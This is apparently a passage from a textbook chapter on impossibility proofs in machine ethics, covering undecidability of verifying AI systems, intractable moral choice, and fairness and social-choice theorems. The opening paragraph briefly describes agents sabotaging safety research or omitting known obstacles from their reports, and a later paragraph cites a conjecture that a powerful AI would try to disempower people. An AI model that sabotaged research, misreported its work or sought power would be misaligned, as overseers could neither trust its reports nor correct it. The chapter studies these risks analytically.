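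Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried about research whose results people can't easily check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they distinguish three ways for automated safety research to go wrong. The agents may sabotage the research. They may find no solution, and everyone knows they failed. Or they may produce convincing work with a serious mistake that neither people nor other agents notice, and the developers go ahead believing the problem is solved. The formula for adding up failures doesn't protect against this, because it assumes engineers can tell a failure from a success. They can on the ward if a nurse is standing by the bed, but when a model leaves known obstacles out of its reports, they may not discover a failure until somebody checks the work by hand.

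## Proofs about computation: undecidable and intractable moral problems

No number of failed designs can prove that every future design will fail, but a mathematical proof sometimes can. An impossibility theorem shows that no system satisfying certain assumptions can have a certain set of properties, and better hardware or more data will never overturn it. People go wrong when they apply such a theorem to systems or goals it doesn't cover, as many readers of *Perceptrons* did. Three questions help to prevent this:

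1. Which systems does the theorem cover?
2. What exactly must those systems do?
3. Which assumption could an engineer drop?

For example, the exclusive-or proof covers only simple perceptrons that must be right for all four combinations of inputs. An engineer could add a layer, or accept three right answers out of four, which a simple perceptron can achieve.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 40 results that bear on AI and sorts them by what makes each task impossible.

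| Mechanism | Why the task is impossible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No finite procedure can settle every case | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes would produce the same data | Working out people's preferences from their behaviour alone |
| Induction | Limited experience fits too many theories | Finding a learning method that beats all others on average over every possible problem |
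| Trade-offs | The requirements cannot all hold at once | Theorems on conflicting values |
| Intractability | The answer exists but takes too long to find | Some calculations of an action's consequences |

The survey marks several entries on its list as unproved and warns that others have hidden assumptions. One entry is a proof that people cannot control an advanced AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that it concerns only control by literal obedience and relies on paradoxical, self-referential commands. The same proof would show that people cannot control each other or even themselves, so it is a poor reason to think that a ward cannot control its care robot.

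### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. Some programs never do, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a short program could test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it halts would require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give a short version of the proof:

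1. Suppose somebody has written a program $H$ that takes the code of any program $P$ and any input $x$, and always answers correctly whether $P$ halts on $x$.
2. Use $H$ to build a new program $D$. Given the code of a program $P$, $D$ uses $H$ to find out whether $P$ halts when its input is its own code. If the answer is yes, $D$ goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, $D$ stops.
3. Now run $D$ on its own code. If $D$ halts, then $H$ answered no, which is wrong. If $D$ loops for ever, then $H$ answered yes, which is also wrong.

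So $H$ cannot exist. The problem is undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case. Running $P$ answers the question only if $P$ halts. If it is still running after a year, we don't know whether it will ever halt.

Many individual programs are still easy to decide. A program without loops or jumps back to earlier instructions always halts, for instance.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice generalised Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any question about a program's behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. "Does this program ever print the letter X?" qualifies, but "Is this program longer than a thousand lines?" does not, because it is about the text of the code. The first question is undecidable because, for any program $P$ and input $x$, we can write a new program that runs $P$ on $x$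 with its output suppressed and then prints an X. The new program prints the X exactly when $P$ halts on $x$, so a program that could always answer the question would also solve the halting problem.

### Why no program can test every AI system

Let $J(i,o)$ be a moral test that returns 1 if output $o$ is acceptable in situation $i$, and 0 if it is not. A system $M$ complies if it passes in every situation:

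$$\forall i:\ J(i, M(i)) = 1$$

Complying is a fact about behaviour, and some systems comply while others don't, so Rice's theorem applies. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also give a more direct argument. Suppose a program $V$ could examine the code of any AI system and always say correctly whether the system complies. Somebody could then build a contrary care robot that runs this program whenever a patient refuses a dose:

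```
Run V on this robot's own code
IF V answers "complies"
THEN press the dose on the patient
ELSE withdraw the cup
```

The robot misbehaves if $V$ approves it and behaves perfectly if $V$ rejects it, so $V$ must either be wrong about this robot or never answer. The robot can contain its own code because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce themselves.

Engineers can't simply ignore such a robot, even though nobody would sell one. A verifier that handles every system except those built to defeat it would need a way to recognise the exceptions, which is another question about what programs do. Brcic and Yampolskiy also list *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021), which extends Rice's theorem to robots and rules out a general method for verifying their ethical and legal behaviour online.

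Englert and colleagues go further and describe a moral decision that is itself undecidable. A railway is about to install software that controls a switch. A robot guard suspects that the software's programmer has hidden an instruction that will, after some sequence of signals, send a trolley into a group of workers. She gives the robot the complete code. The robot must hold her if the software could ever do this and release her if it could not. There is always a right choice, and the code contains everything the robot needs to know, yet no program can make the right choice for every piece of code.

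Even a truthful promise from the programmer that her software always finishes quickly doesn't help. For any program $P$, she could write software that reads a list of $n$ signals, runs $P$ for $n$ steps, and misdirects the trolley only if $P$ has halted by then. This software always finishes, in time roughly proportional to $n$, but some list makes it dangerous if and only if $P$ halts.

The railway could avoid the problem by no longer requiring the robot to judge every possible program. The robot could instead refuse to install software that comes without a formal proof of safety, which a program can check step by step. The workers would be safe, but the robot would sometimes turn away an honest programmer who couldn't supply a proof.

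### Passamonti's argument

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to argue that some machines can never be moral agents. His target is machines that are explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense and that learn their principles from data. The argument has four steps:

1. To reason morally, an agent must work out whether an action has a moral property, such as being permissible, and whether it is consistent with the agent's existing commitments.
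2. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation, and in time.
3. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can determine in advance whether an artificial agent will reach a decision or go on calculating for ever.
4. Nobody can therefore guarantee that the agent will always decide, so it is not a moral agent.

He illustrates this with a military drone on its way to bomb enemy aircraft. A group of civilians suddenly gathers beside the target, perhaps as human shields. The drone starts to reconsider, but if its calculation never ends, it carries on with its last decision and strikes, killing the civilians without ever having decided to.

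Step 3 misapplies the theorem. Turing proved that every checker fails on *some* program and input:

$$\forall H\ \exists (P,x):\ H \text{ fails on } (P,x)$$

Passamonti needs a particular drone on which *every* checker fails:

$$\exists (P,x)\ \forall H:\ H \text{ fails on } (P,x)$$

The second statement is false. If one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them is right about any given drone in any given situation. This doesn't tell the air force which program is right, but it shows that the theorem doesn't make any single drone unpredictable. Engineers would study a real drone's code, and they might well be able to prove that it always reaches a decision.

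Learned machines are a strange target for this argument. Passamonti picks them because nobody can read what they have learned, but we can know when they will finish without reading it. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, for each input, whatever it has learned. A rule-based program with a badly written loop is more likely to run forever, yet Passamonti leaves open whether his conclusion applies to rule-based machines.

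A time limit also guarantees a decision. The drone could reconsider for up to two seconds, then abort if it hasn't finished. Passamonti might reply that a drone that aborts because its time ran out hasn't made a moral judgement. Perhaps it hasn't, but its designers made one when they chose the policy "If in doubt, don't fire", and aborting spares the civilians either way. A time limit doesn't make the drone's decisions good, but Passamonti's argument is about whether it decides at all.

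He also assumes that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", but people freeze in emergencies, and nobody can guarantee in advance that a particular officer won't. If human thought is a kind of computation, the halting problem applies to it too. The theorem doesn't show that human thought is anything else, so that claim would need a separate argument. Englert and colleagues are more careful and explicitly make no claim about whether a human guard could always judge the switch software correctly.

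Step 4 wouldn't follow even from a correct version of step 3, because a machine could reach a decision every time even if nobody can prove beforehand that it will. Engineers can still learn from Passamonti's example that a machine should not continue a dangerous action just because it has run out of time to reconsider it.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) makes a similar leap when it uses theorems by Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, so no general method predicts everything a machine of that kind might do, but its behavior in routine tasks, such as opening a spreadsheet, is still predictable.

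### Building systems that can be checked

A hospital buying a robot needs assurance about that robot, not a method that works for every conceivable program. In the journal version of their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues argue that engineers should therefore build systems that are easy to verify, instead of training a system and then trying to verify it. Engineers would start with a few parts that provably comply with the moral test, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve compliance. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way, all of which would comply.

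Their simplest design is a filter:

1. The model proposes an output.
2. A program called the judge applies the moral test $J$ to it.
3. If the output passes, the system uses it. Otherwise the system substitutes a default output that passes the test.

This system complies no matter how bad the model is, as long as the model and the judge both halt. Even the contrary robot would withdraw the cup if it had a filter and a time limit. Arkin's ethical governor works in much the same way, and so do the classifiers that some companies use to block harmful answers from language models. But those classifiers learn what to block from examples, so there is no proof that they catch everything.

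Loops can break the guarantee. A language model produces each word in a fixed number of operations, but an AI agent may call the model again and again until the task is done, which could be never. Some developers deliberately make reasoning models think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop. Melo and colleagues recommend a limit on the total number of steps, after which the system enters a final state that it cannot leave. They also suggest giving the system a score that falls as time passes:

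$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

$R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$, and the penalty $C(t)$ grows until it exceeds any possible reward. The step limit seems safer, because the falling score affects only a system that actually tries to maximise it.

Halting is not enough to make compliance decidable, though Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. The railway software always halts, and the robot still can't judge it. A *fixed* limit on the number of steps helps. A program that must stop within a million steps can read only a limited amount of input, so there are finitely many cases to check. If the limit grows with the length of the input, there may be infinitely many.

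The filter needs a judge, a program that decides, for every situation and output, whether the output is acceptable. Somebody has to write it, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining it is the main practical difficulty. On the ward, the judge would have to tell from camera and microphone data whether a patient has refused, which is the problem the engineers started with. Melo and colleagues also require every situation to have at least one acceptable output that the filter can use as a default, but an aircraft with a failed engine may have none.

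A judge that checks one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up over several. Offering a dose once is fine, and so is offering it again after half an hour, but forty offers in a day amount to pestering. The situation given to the judge would need to include the patient's history.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever guarantee safety with 100% certainty, although probabilistic guarantees are attainable. Undecidability, one of their reasons, is not a good enough reason for this, since the model checker in the Bristol study proved something about every case it covered. They argue more convincingly that a proof about a robot's program cannot cover everything that may happen to the robot, because nobody completely knows the laws of the physical world.

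### Decidable but too slow

Strictly speaking, undecidability doesn't apply to real computers, because they have finite memory and therefore finitely many states. In principle, a larger computer could check them all. Melo and colleagues reply that someone would then need a still larger computer to check that one, and that the number of cases soon becomes too large to check. An input of $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible values. The model checker's 65,536 cases were $2^{16}$. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 10,000 bits, which allows $2^{10{,}000}$ pictures, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

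Computer scientists call a problem intractable if every method of solving it becomes too slow to be practical as the problem grows. They usually draw the line at polynomial time, so a problem with an input of size $n$ counts as tractable if some program solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies this standard to moral problems, beginning with machines that choose actions by their consequences.

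To isolate the difficulty of choosing, he first assumes that the machine can predict and score any option perfectly in one step. Finding the best single action out of $n$ is then easy, because the machine scores each one and keeps the best. But a machine can often take several actions whose effects interact. For example, two medicines may each help a patient but be dangerous together. If the machine has no prior information about how actions interact, it has to score every combination, because any it skips might be the best.

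The wheeled robot in Bristol simulated 30 actions every half second, or 60 a second. At that rate, the search would take this long:

| Task | Options for $n$ actions | 4 actions | 30 actions | Time for 30 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single action | $n$ | 4 | 30 | 0.5 seconds |
| Best set of one or two | $n(n+1)/2$ | 10 | 465 | 8 seconds |
| Best set of any size | $2^n - 1$ | 15 | 1,073,741,823 | 207 days |
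| Best sequence of any length | $\lfloor e\,n! \rfloor - 1$ | 64 | $7.2 \times 10^{32}$ | $4 \times 10^{23}$ years |

The last row applies when order matters, such as when a robot has to wake a patient before giving her a tablet. No action appears twice in the same set or sequence. The times are underestimates, because simulating a long plan takes longer than simulating one action.

A computer a thousand times faster would search the sets of 30 actions in about five hours, but searching the sets of 40 would again take about seven months. Small problems do not need a faster computer, because with four actions the robot could score all 64 sequences in just over a second.

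If the actions don't interact, the value of a set is the sum of the values of its members, so the machine can include every action with a positive value and avoid the exponential growth. Most real cases are probably in between, with a few dangerous combinations among many harmless ones, and a designer who knows which combinations matter can eliminate most of the search.

### What approximation and restricted problems recover

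A machine may not need the best option. An approximation algorithm finds an answer provably within a certain distance of the best, and for many intractable problems it does so in polynomial time. Stenseke concentrates on exact answers, partly because somebody would have to justify how far a moral decision may fall short of the best. That worry is fair, but people often settle such questions, as the ward did when it accepted 99% reliability.

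For some problems, even approximation is hard. Real machines have to predict consequences for themselves, and they often use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Calculating an exact probability in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to a guaranteed accuracy, meaning that a fast general method for either task would also yield fast methods for thousands of problems whose solutions are quick to check but seem slow to find. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as $P \ne NP$, but nobody has proved it.

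Stenseke also describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. A child whom nobody is watching may misbehave, and the babysitters lose track of what she is doing. Assigning the babysitters optimally is a "restless bandit" problem. On standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation to the best solution for the general form of this problem. Kindergartens still manage, because they don't need the best schedule and because children are more predictable than the worst case that the proof allows.

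Restricting the problem often makes it tractable again:

- In a network where each event depends only on the one before it, the machine can calculate exact probabilities quickly, working along the chain one link at a time.
- If no probability in the network is close to zero, a fast method can give good approximations.
- If a plan may contain at most three actions, there are only 4,525 sets to choose from among 30 actions, and the Bristol robot would need about 75 seconds.

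Each restriction is useful only if it holds in the situations the system will actually face. Excluding probabilities near zero is awkward for a safety system, because the accidents it is meant to prevent are often rare. A limit of three actions also doesn't help when a rescue requires four.

Written rules can avoid much of the calculation. Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues compared several ways of checking whether a plan is morally permissible. Checking it against rules about the actions themselves took time proportional to the size of the problem, while a utilitarian check of its consequences was intractable. But as Stenseke also notes, rules are quick only once the machine knows what situation it is in. Applying the rule "If the patient refuses, withdraw the cup" takes almost no computation, but recognising a refusal may take a great deal.

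He concludes from his results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This seems right if perfect means finding the best option in every situation, however complicated. His results would also rule out perfect people, assuming human thought has the same limits. The conclusion is a weak objection to building a moral machine, since few people have asked for a perfect one.

### Which claims the proofs support

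| Result | What it rules out | What an engineer could change | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | One program that correctly judges every program | Judge only systems built to be checked | No system can |
| The railway guard | A robot that decides correctly about any switch software | Reject software without a proof | No system can |
| Passamonti's argument | Nothing, because it misapplies the theorem | Nothing needs to change | None |
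| Searching all sets of actions | A quick exact choice when many actions interact in unknown ways | Use fewer actions, shorter plans or knowledge of the interactions | Present technology cannot, if there are enough actions |
| Hardness of approximation | A fast method that is nearly right on every network | Use simpler networks | No system can, if $P \ne NP$ |

"No system" in this table means no computer program. Englert and colleagues note that the halting problem applies to every known type of digital computer and to ordinary quantum computers. The proof cannot settle whether the halting problem also applies to people, or to machines that work on some unknown principle.

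The claim about searching sets of actions depends on how many actions there are and how fast the computer is. With 30 actions, a robot that ran 60 simulations a second was too slow to search every set, but a computer that scored a billion sets a second would finish in about one second. With 100 actions, a computer that scored a billion billion sets a second would still need about 40,000 years. A team that wants to call its goal intractable should therefore state how many options the machine has, how long it has to choose, and how close to the best its choice must be.

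The ward's specification involves very few options. The robot doesn't have to judge other programs or search through a billion plans, so none of these theorems gives its engineers a reason to stop.

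## Proofs that moral requirements conflict

Sometimes a system can meet either of two requirements but not both, as with the ward that wanted its robot never to press a patient and also wanted every dose swallowed. For two requirements $R_1$ and $R_2$ on a system $s$, the situation is

$$\exists s\,R_1(s), \qquad \exists s\,R_2(s), \qquad \neg\exists s\,[R_1(s) \land R_2(s)]$$

The proof of such a conflict starts from the requirements themselves, so nobody has to build anything first, and failed robots would not make the proof stronger. The proof also applies to people, whereas Turing's and Rice's theorems are about computer programs. The conflict on the ward is obvious, but others are harder to notice because each requirement sounds like part of the same goal. Brcic and Yampolskiy list theorems of this type about fairness, future populations and voting. As with the proofs about computation,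 an engineer needs to know which assumption or requirement could be dropped.

### Fair scores for defendants

COMPAS is a program that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. The data supported this claim, but they also supported the reply from COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received one did reoffend.

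Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, show why a better program would not have ended the argument. They consider three conditions on a score between 0 and 1:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
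- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same base rate (the share of people who reoffend) or if it predicts perfectly.

The proof is short in the version that Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, sketch. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the base rates of groups $a$ and $b$. The balance conditions mean that reoffenders have the same average score $u$ in both groups, and everyone else has the same average score $v$. Calibration means that each group's average score equals its base rate. So

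$$p_a = p_a u + (1-p_a)v, \qquad p_b = p_b u + (1-p_b)v$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$p_a - p_b = (p_a - p_b)(u - v)$$

If the base rates differ, $u - v$ must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every reoffender must score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so the same limit applies to judges who estimate risks by hand, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out.

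### Where the false positives come from

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for plain high-risk and low-risk labels. It uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- $p$ is the base rate.
- $PPV$, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- $FNR$, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label.
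- $FPR$, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label.

In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and $pN(1-FNR)$ of those have a high-risk label. These correct labels make up a share $PPV$ of all the high-risk labels, so for each correct one there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the $(1-p)N$ people who don't reoffend gives

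$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same $PPV$ and $FNR$ but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless there are no false positives or no reoffender gets a high-risk label. Suppose each group has 1,200 people, a $PPV$ of 0.6 and an $FNR$ of 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| People who reoffend | 600 | 300 |
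| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 420 | 210 |
| Others with a high-risk label | 280 | 140 |
| People who don't reoffend | 600 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 280/600 = 0.47 | 140/900 = 0.16 |

Among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk label. The court can remove that difference only by creating another. If it cancels two-thirds of group A's high-risk labels at random, the false positive rates match, but the tool misses 77% of group A's reoffenders. Alternatively, the court can ignore the tool for four-sevenths of group B and give 70% of those people a high-risk label at random. The false positive and false negative rates then match across the groups, but two out of three high-risk labels in group B are wrong.

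| What differs between the groups | $FPR$ (A, B) | $FNR$ (A, B) | $PPV$ (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.47, 0.16 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| False negative rate | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.77, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.33 |

No court would want to decide at random. A better tool could improve the numbers in every row, but it couldn't make all three pairs match unless it were perfect.

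In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal $PPV$ and $FNR$, the identity would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high as for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to 2, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Catching more reoffenders at the same $PPV$ produces more false positives. The base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but they did not determine how it was split between false positives and false negatives. The base rates may themselves be distorted, since a record of reoffending depends partly on whom the police arrest.

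### How close a system can get

Equal base rates remove the conflict, so one approach is to adjust the data until the rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues that did this by resampling hiring data. The resampling seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

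Changing the real base rates would be more convincing. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider cases where people respond to incentives, such as a fine for breaking a regulation. Their method first adds randomness to the decisions until the error rates are equal. It then adjusts the penalties until both groups comply at the same rate, which makes the $PPV$s equal too. The same decision may then carry a larger penalty for one group than for the other. Many people accept fines that rise with income, which already work somewhat like this, but few would accept longer sentences for one race.

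Engineers can also settle for near equality. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a nearly fair score still needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but "nearly" can allow sizeable differences. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and again a $PPV$ of 0.6 and an $FNR$ of 0.3, the false positive rates are 0.47 and 0.31, 16 points apart. If the $PPV$s are instead 0.625 and 0.575, and the $FNR$s 0.325 and 0.275, the false positive rates become 0.405 and 0.357, and no measure differs by more than five points. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.25, the same adjustment leaves the false positive rates 23 points apart.

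Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, looked for such near misses in five real datasets. They tried 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race, and in 29 of them they found a selection of people that kept all three measures close. With a tolerance of five points, they found solutions for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points and sometimes 20.

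The size of the gap between base rates is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a solution exists. On a Ukrainian school exam in German, the rural and urban base rates were 27% and 9%, and no selection worked. For predicting long journeys to work in New York, the base rates of different racial groups were up to 21 points apart, but solutions existed for lists of 5% to 55% of the people. Part of the reason is that the identity contains the odds $p/(1-p)$, which differed by a factor of about 4 in the exam data but only 2.4 in the New York data.

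These results are encouraging, but they make fairness look easier than it is, because Bell and colleagues searched for fair selections among people whose outcomes they already knew. A real tool has to select people before anyone knows their outcomes, and the researchers leave open how to find a model that would make those fair selections.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ, even if their base rates are equal, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another one. The proof doesn't show that the extra criterion matters to anyone, so a hospital can still reasonably choose a few criteria that do.

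### Comparing populations

Philosophers have proved similar theorems about which populations are better than others. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies several by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to machines. The simplest uses four conditions, which say roughly this:

- Quality: some population in which everyone has an excellent life is at least as good as any population, however large, of lives barely worth living.
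- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding extra people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to have an equal life somewhere in between, even if it is only slightly better than the worst-off had.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, the equal one is better.

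Each condition is hard to reject, but together they rank populations in a circle. In this example, welfare is a number, and 1 to 3 means a life barely worth living. The example starts with 1,000 people at 100, the population that the quality condition favours.

1. Raise them to 101 and add 199,000 people at 1. By dominance addition, this is no worse.
2. Put all 200,000 people at 2. If 199,000 is enough people for inequality aversion to apply, this is at least as good again.
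3. Put all 200,000 at 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.

So 200,000 people at 3 are better than 1,000 people at 100, which contradicts the quality condition. The second step might require a different number of extra people, but the argument would be the same.

No complete and consistent ranking of populations can therefore meet all four conditions. A machine that maximises total welfare breaks the quality condition. Maximising average welfare avoids that, but it can lead a machine to add a few tortured people rather than a great many mildly happy ones, because the tortured people lower the average less.

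Eckersley concludes that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single exact objective. He argues that learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't help either, because it may look sensible for today's population but absurd for a much larger one. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a machine while people disagree so much.

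He would rather leave the machine uncertain. It could treat some pairs of populations as impossible to compare. If only one comparison in the circle were left undecided, the other three would settle it, so at least two must be left undecided. Alternatively, the machine could attach a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be a quarter or more. In a circle of $n$ comparisons, at least one must have a probability of $1/n$ or more of being broken.

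A machine that is uncertain about its objective still has to decide what to do. It can ask a person, which is a real advantage when one is available, or it can wait or choose at random. Eckersley concedes that it will sometimes violate the conditions, if only by doing nothing. He also conjectures, but doesn't prove, that a powerful machine that is certain of an open-ended objective would nearly always try to disempower everyone else.

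The theorem is a good reason not to give a machine a complete ranking of every possible population, but a weak reason to deny an exact objective to a machine with a narrower job. Eckersley replies that even ordinary medical systems affect how long people live and whether they have children. This may be true of a program that plans a national health budget, but the ward's robot only has to put down a cup and never compares populations of different sizes.

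### Combining people's rankings

A team might hope to avoid such questions by asking people what they want and combining the answers. Suppose the ward asks three groups, each with one vote, what its robot should do after a refusal.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Offer again later | Call a nurse | Leave |
| Nurses | Call a nurse | Leave | Offer again later |
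| Patients | Leave | Offer again later | Call a nurse |

Offering again beats calling a nurse, calling a nurse beats leaving, and leaving beats offering again, each by two votes to one. Whichever of these the robot does, a majority would prefer one of the others.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. With at least three options and a finite group of voters, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

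- It gives a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings the voters submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No voter is a dictator whose preferences always prevail.

Each of the usual ways around the theorem gives up part of this list. One works only when the voters' rankings follow a certain pattern. For example, the question might be whether to wait 10, 30 or 60 minutes before a second offer. If everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, an odd number of voters will always produce a consistent majority ranking. A points system, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, gives up the condition about pairs, so adding a third option can reverse the order of the other two. The ward could also ask how strongly people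 feel, which a ranking leaves out, but it would then have to decide whether one patient's "8 out of 10" means the same as another's.

Eckersley thinks Arrow's theorem may matter less for AI, because an AI system does not have to treat different people's preferences as incomparable. This is a fair point, but someone still has to choose the scale for comparing them. He also attributes Arrow's result partly to the need to discourage tactical voting, but that requirement comes from a related theorem from the 1970s and is not one of Arrow's conditions.

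### Which requirement to relax, and who may choose it

An engineer who finds a conflict should work out what harm each way of relaxing the requirements would do, and to whom. In the example with the two groups of defendants, letting the false positive rates differ harms people in group A who would never have reoffended. Letting the false negative rates differ gives more reoffenders in group A a low-risk label, which harms their future victims. Letting the $PPV$s differ gives many more people in group B a high-risk label they don't deserve. Skill in statistics doesn't give an engineer the authority to choose between these people. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a choice, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

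When requirements conflict, the law sometimes determines which one can be relaxed. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of discrimination. A company hiring in the US therefore cannot relax the requirement on selection rates just because its engineers find that convenient. In a hospital, a patient who is able to decide for herself generally has a legal right to refuse treatment, so the requirement to drop is that every patient take every dose.

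Where the law leaves the choice open, a body that answers to the people affected, such as a court authority or a hospital board, should make it, rather than the company selling the tool. Bell and colleagues recommend consulting those people and subject experts, and setting the tolerance in advance. A team that sets it afterwards can pick whatever figure its system meets. Consultation may also end in a circle, as the ward's vote did, so the board needs to say beforehand who decides if that happens.

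Engineers can then optimise within that choice. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) show how to do this for a court that insists on equally reliable labels. Their algorithm keeps the reliability of both high-risk and low-risk labels exactly equal across the groups, then brings the error rates as close together as that allows. The resulting classifier is often nearly as accurate as the best one with equally reliable labels.

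### Conflict or fault?

A team whose tool treats two groups differently may use a proof of conflict as an excuse, blaming the theorem when the cause is a bug, poor data or a badly chosen threshold. Benger and Ligett describe, for example, how applying the same cut-off to two groups will generally make the labels more reliable for one group than for the other, even if the score is perfectly calibrated in both. Using different decision rules for the two groups can often resolve this apparent conflict between requirements.

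The team can do the first check without a machine. It writes down the requirements and tries to derive a contradiction, as in the proofs above, then confirms that the proof's assumptions hold for its own data. If one person or system meets every requirement at once, the requirements don't contradict each other. For example, some human assistants are both persistent and obedient, so those two aims are compatible, although OpenAI found them hard to combine in its agents. By contrast, the Bristol rescue requirement failed this check in some starting positions and had to be restated.

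If there is a real conflict, the next step is to calculate how much of the failure it explains. Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound for two kinds of unfairness in yes-or-no decisions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap between the groups' selection rates, and let $\rho$ be the gap in their false positive rates or in their true positive rates ($TPR = 1 - FNR$), whichever is larger. Then in each group

$$|TPR - FPR| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_a - p_b|}$$

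The left-hand side measures how well the decisions separate reoffenders from others. In the version of the example where only the $PPV$s differ, $TPR - FPR$ is 0.233 in both groups and the base rates are 0.25 apart, so the total unfairness $\varepsilon + \rho$ must be at least 0.058. The total is exactly 0.058, because the error rates match and the selection rates are 58.3% and 52.5%. No redesign could reduce this total without making the decisions less informative. If another tool separated people equally well but had a total unfairness of 0.20, the conflict would account for less than a third of it.

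Matsui Smola and Smola tested several methods that try to remove information about group membership from data before training. On three datasets, including COMPAS, most results fell well short of the bound. The theorem does not explain this shortfall, though some of it may come from the data, because the bound is not always attainable. They therefore also provide a calculation that finds the best trade-off available for a given score. A team whose tool is far from that trade-off should look for a fault.

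Fixing a fault can improve one measure without making any other worse, but when a tool is already at the best trade-off for its score, adjusting the thresholds can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another or make the tool less informative. Better information about the defendants may still help, because a more accurate score can bring the tool closer to perfect prediction, which is one of the exceptions to the theorem.

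## Philosophical arguments that machines cannot be moral

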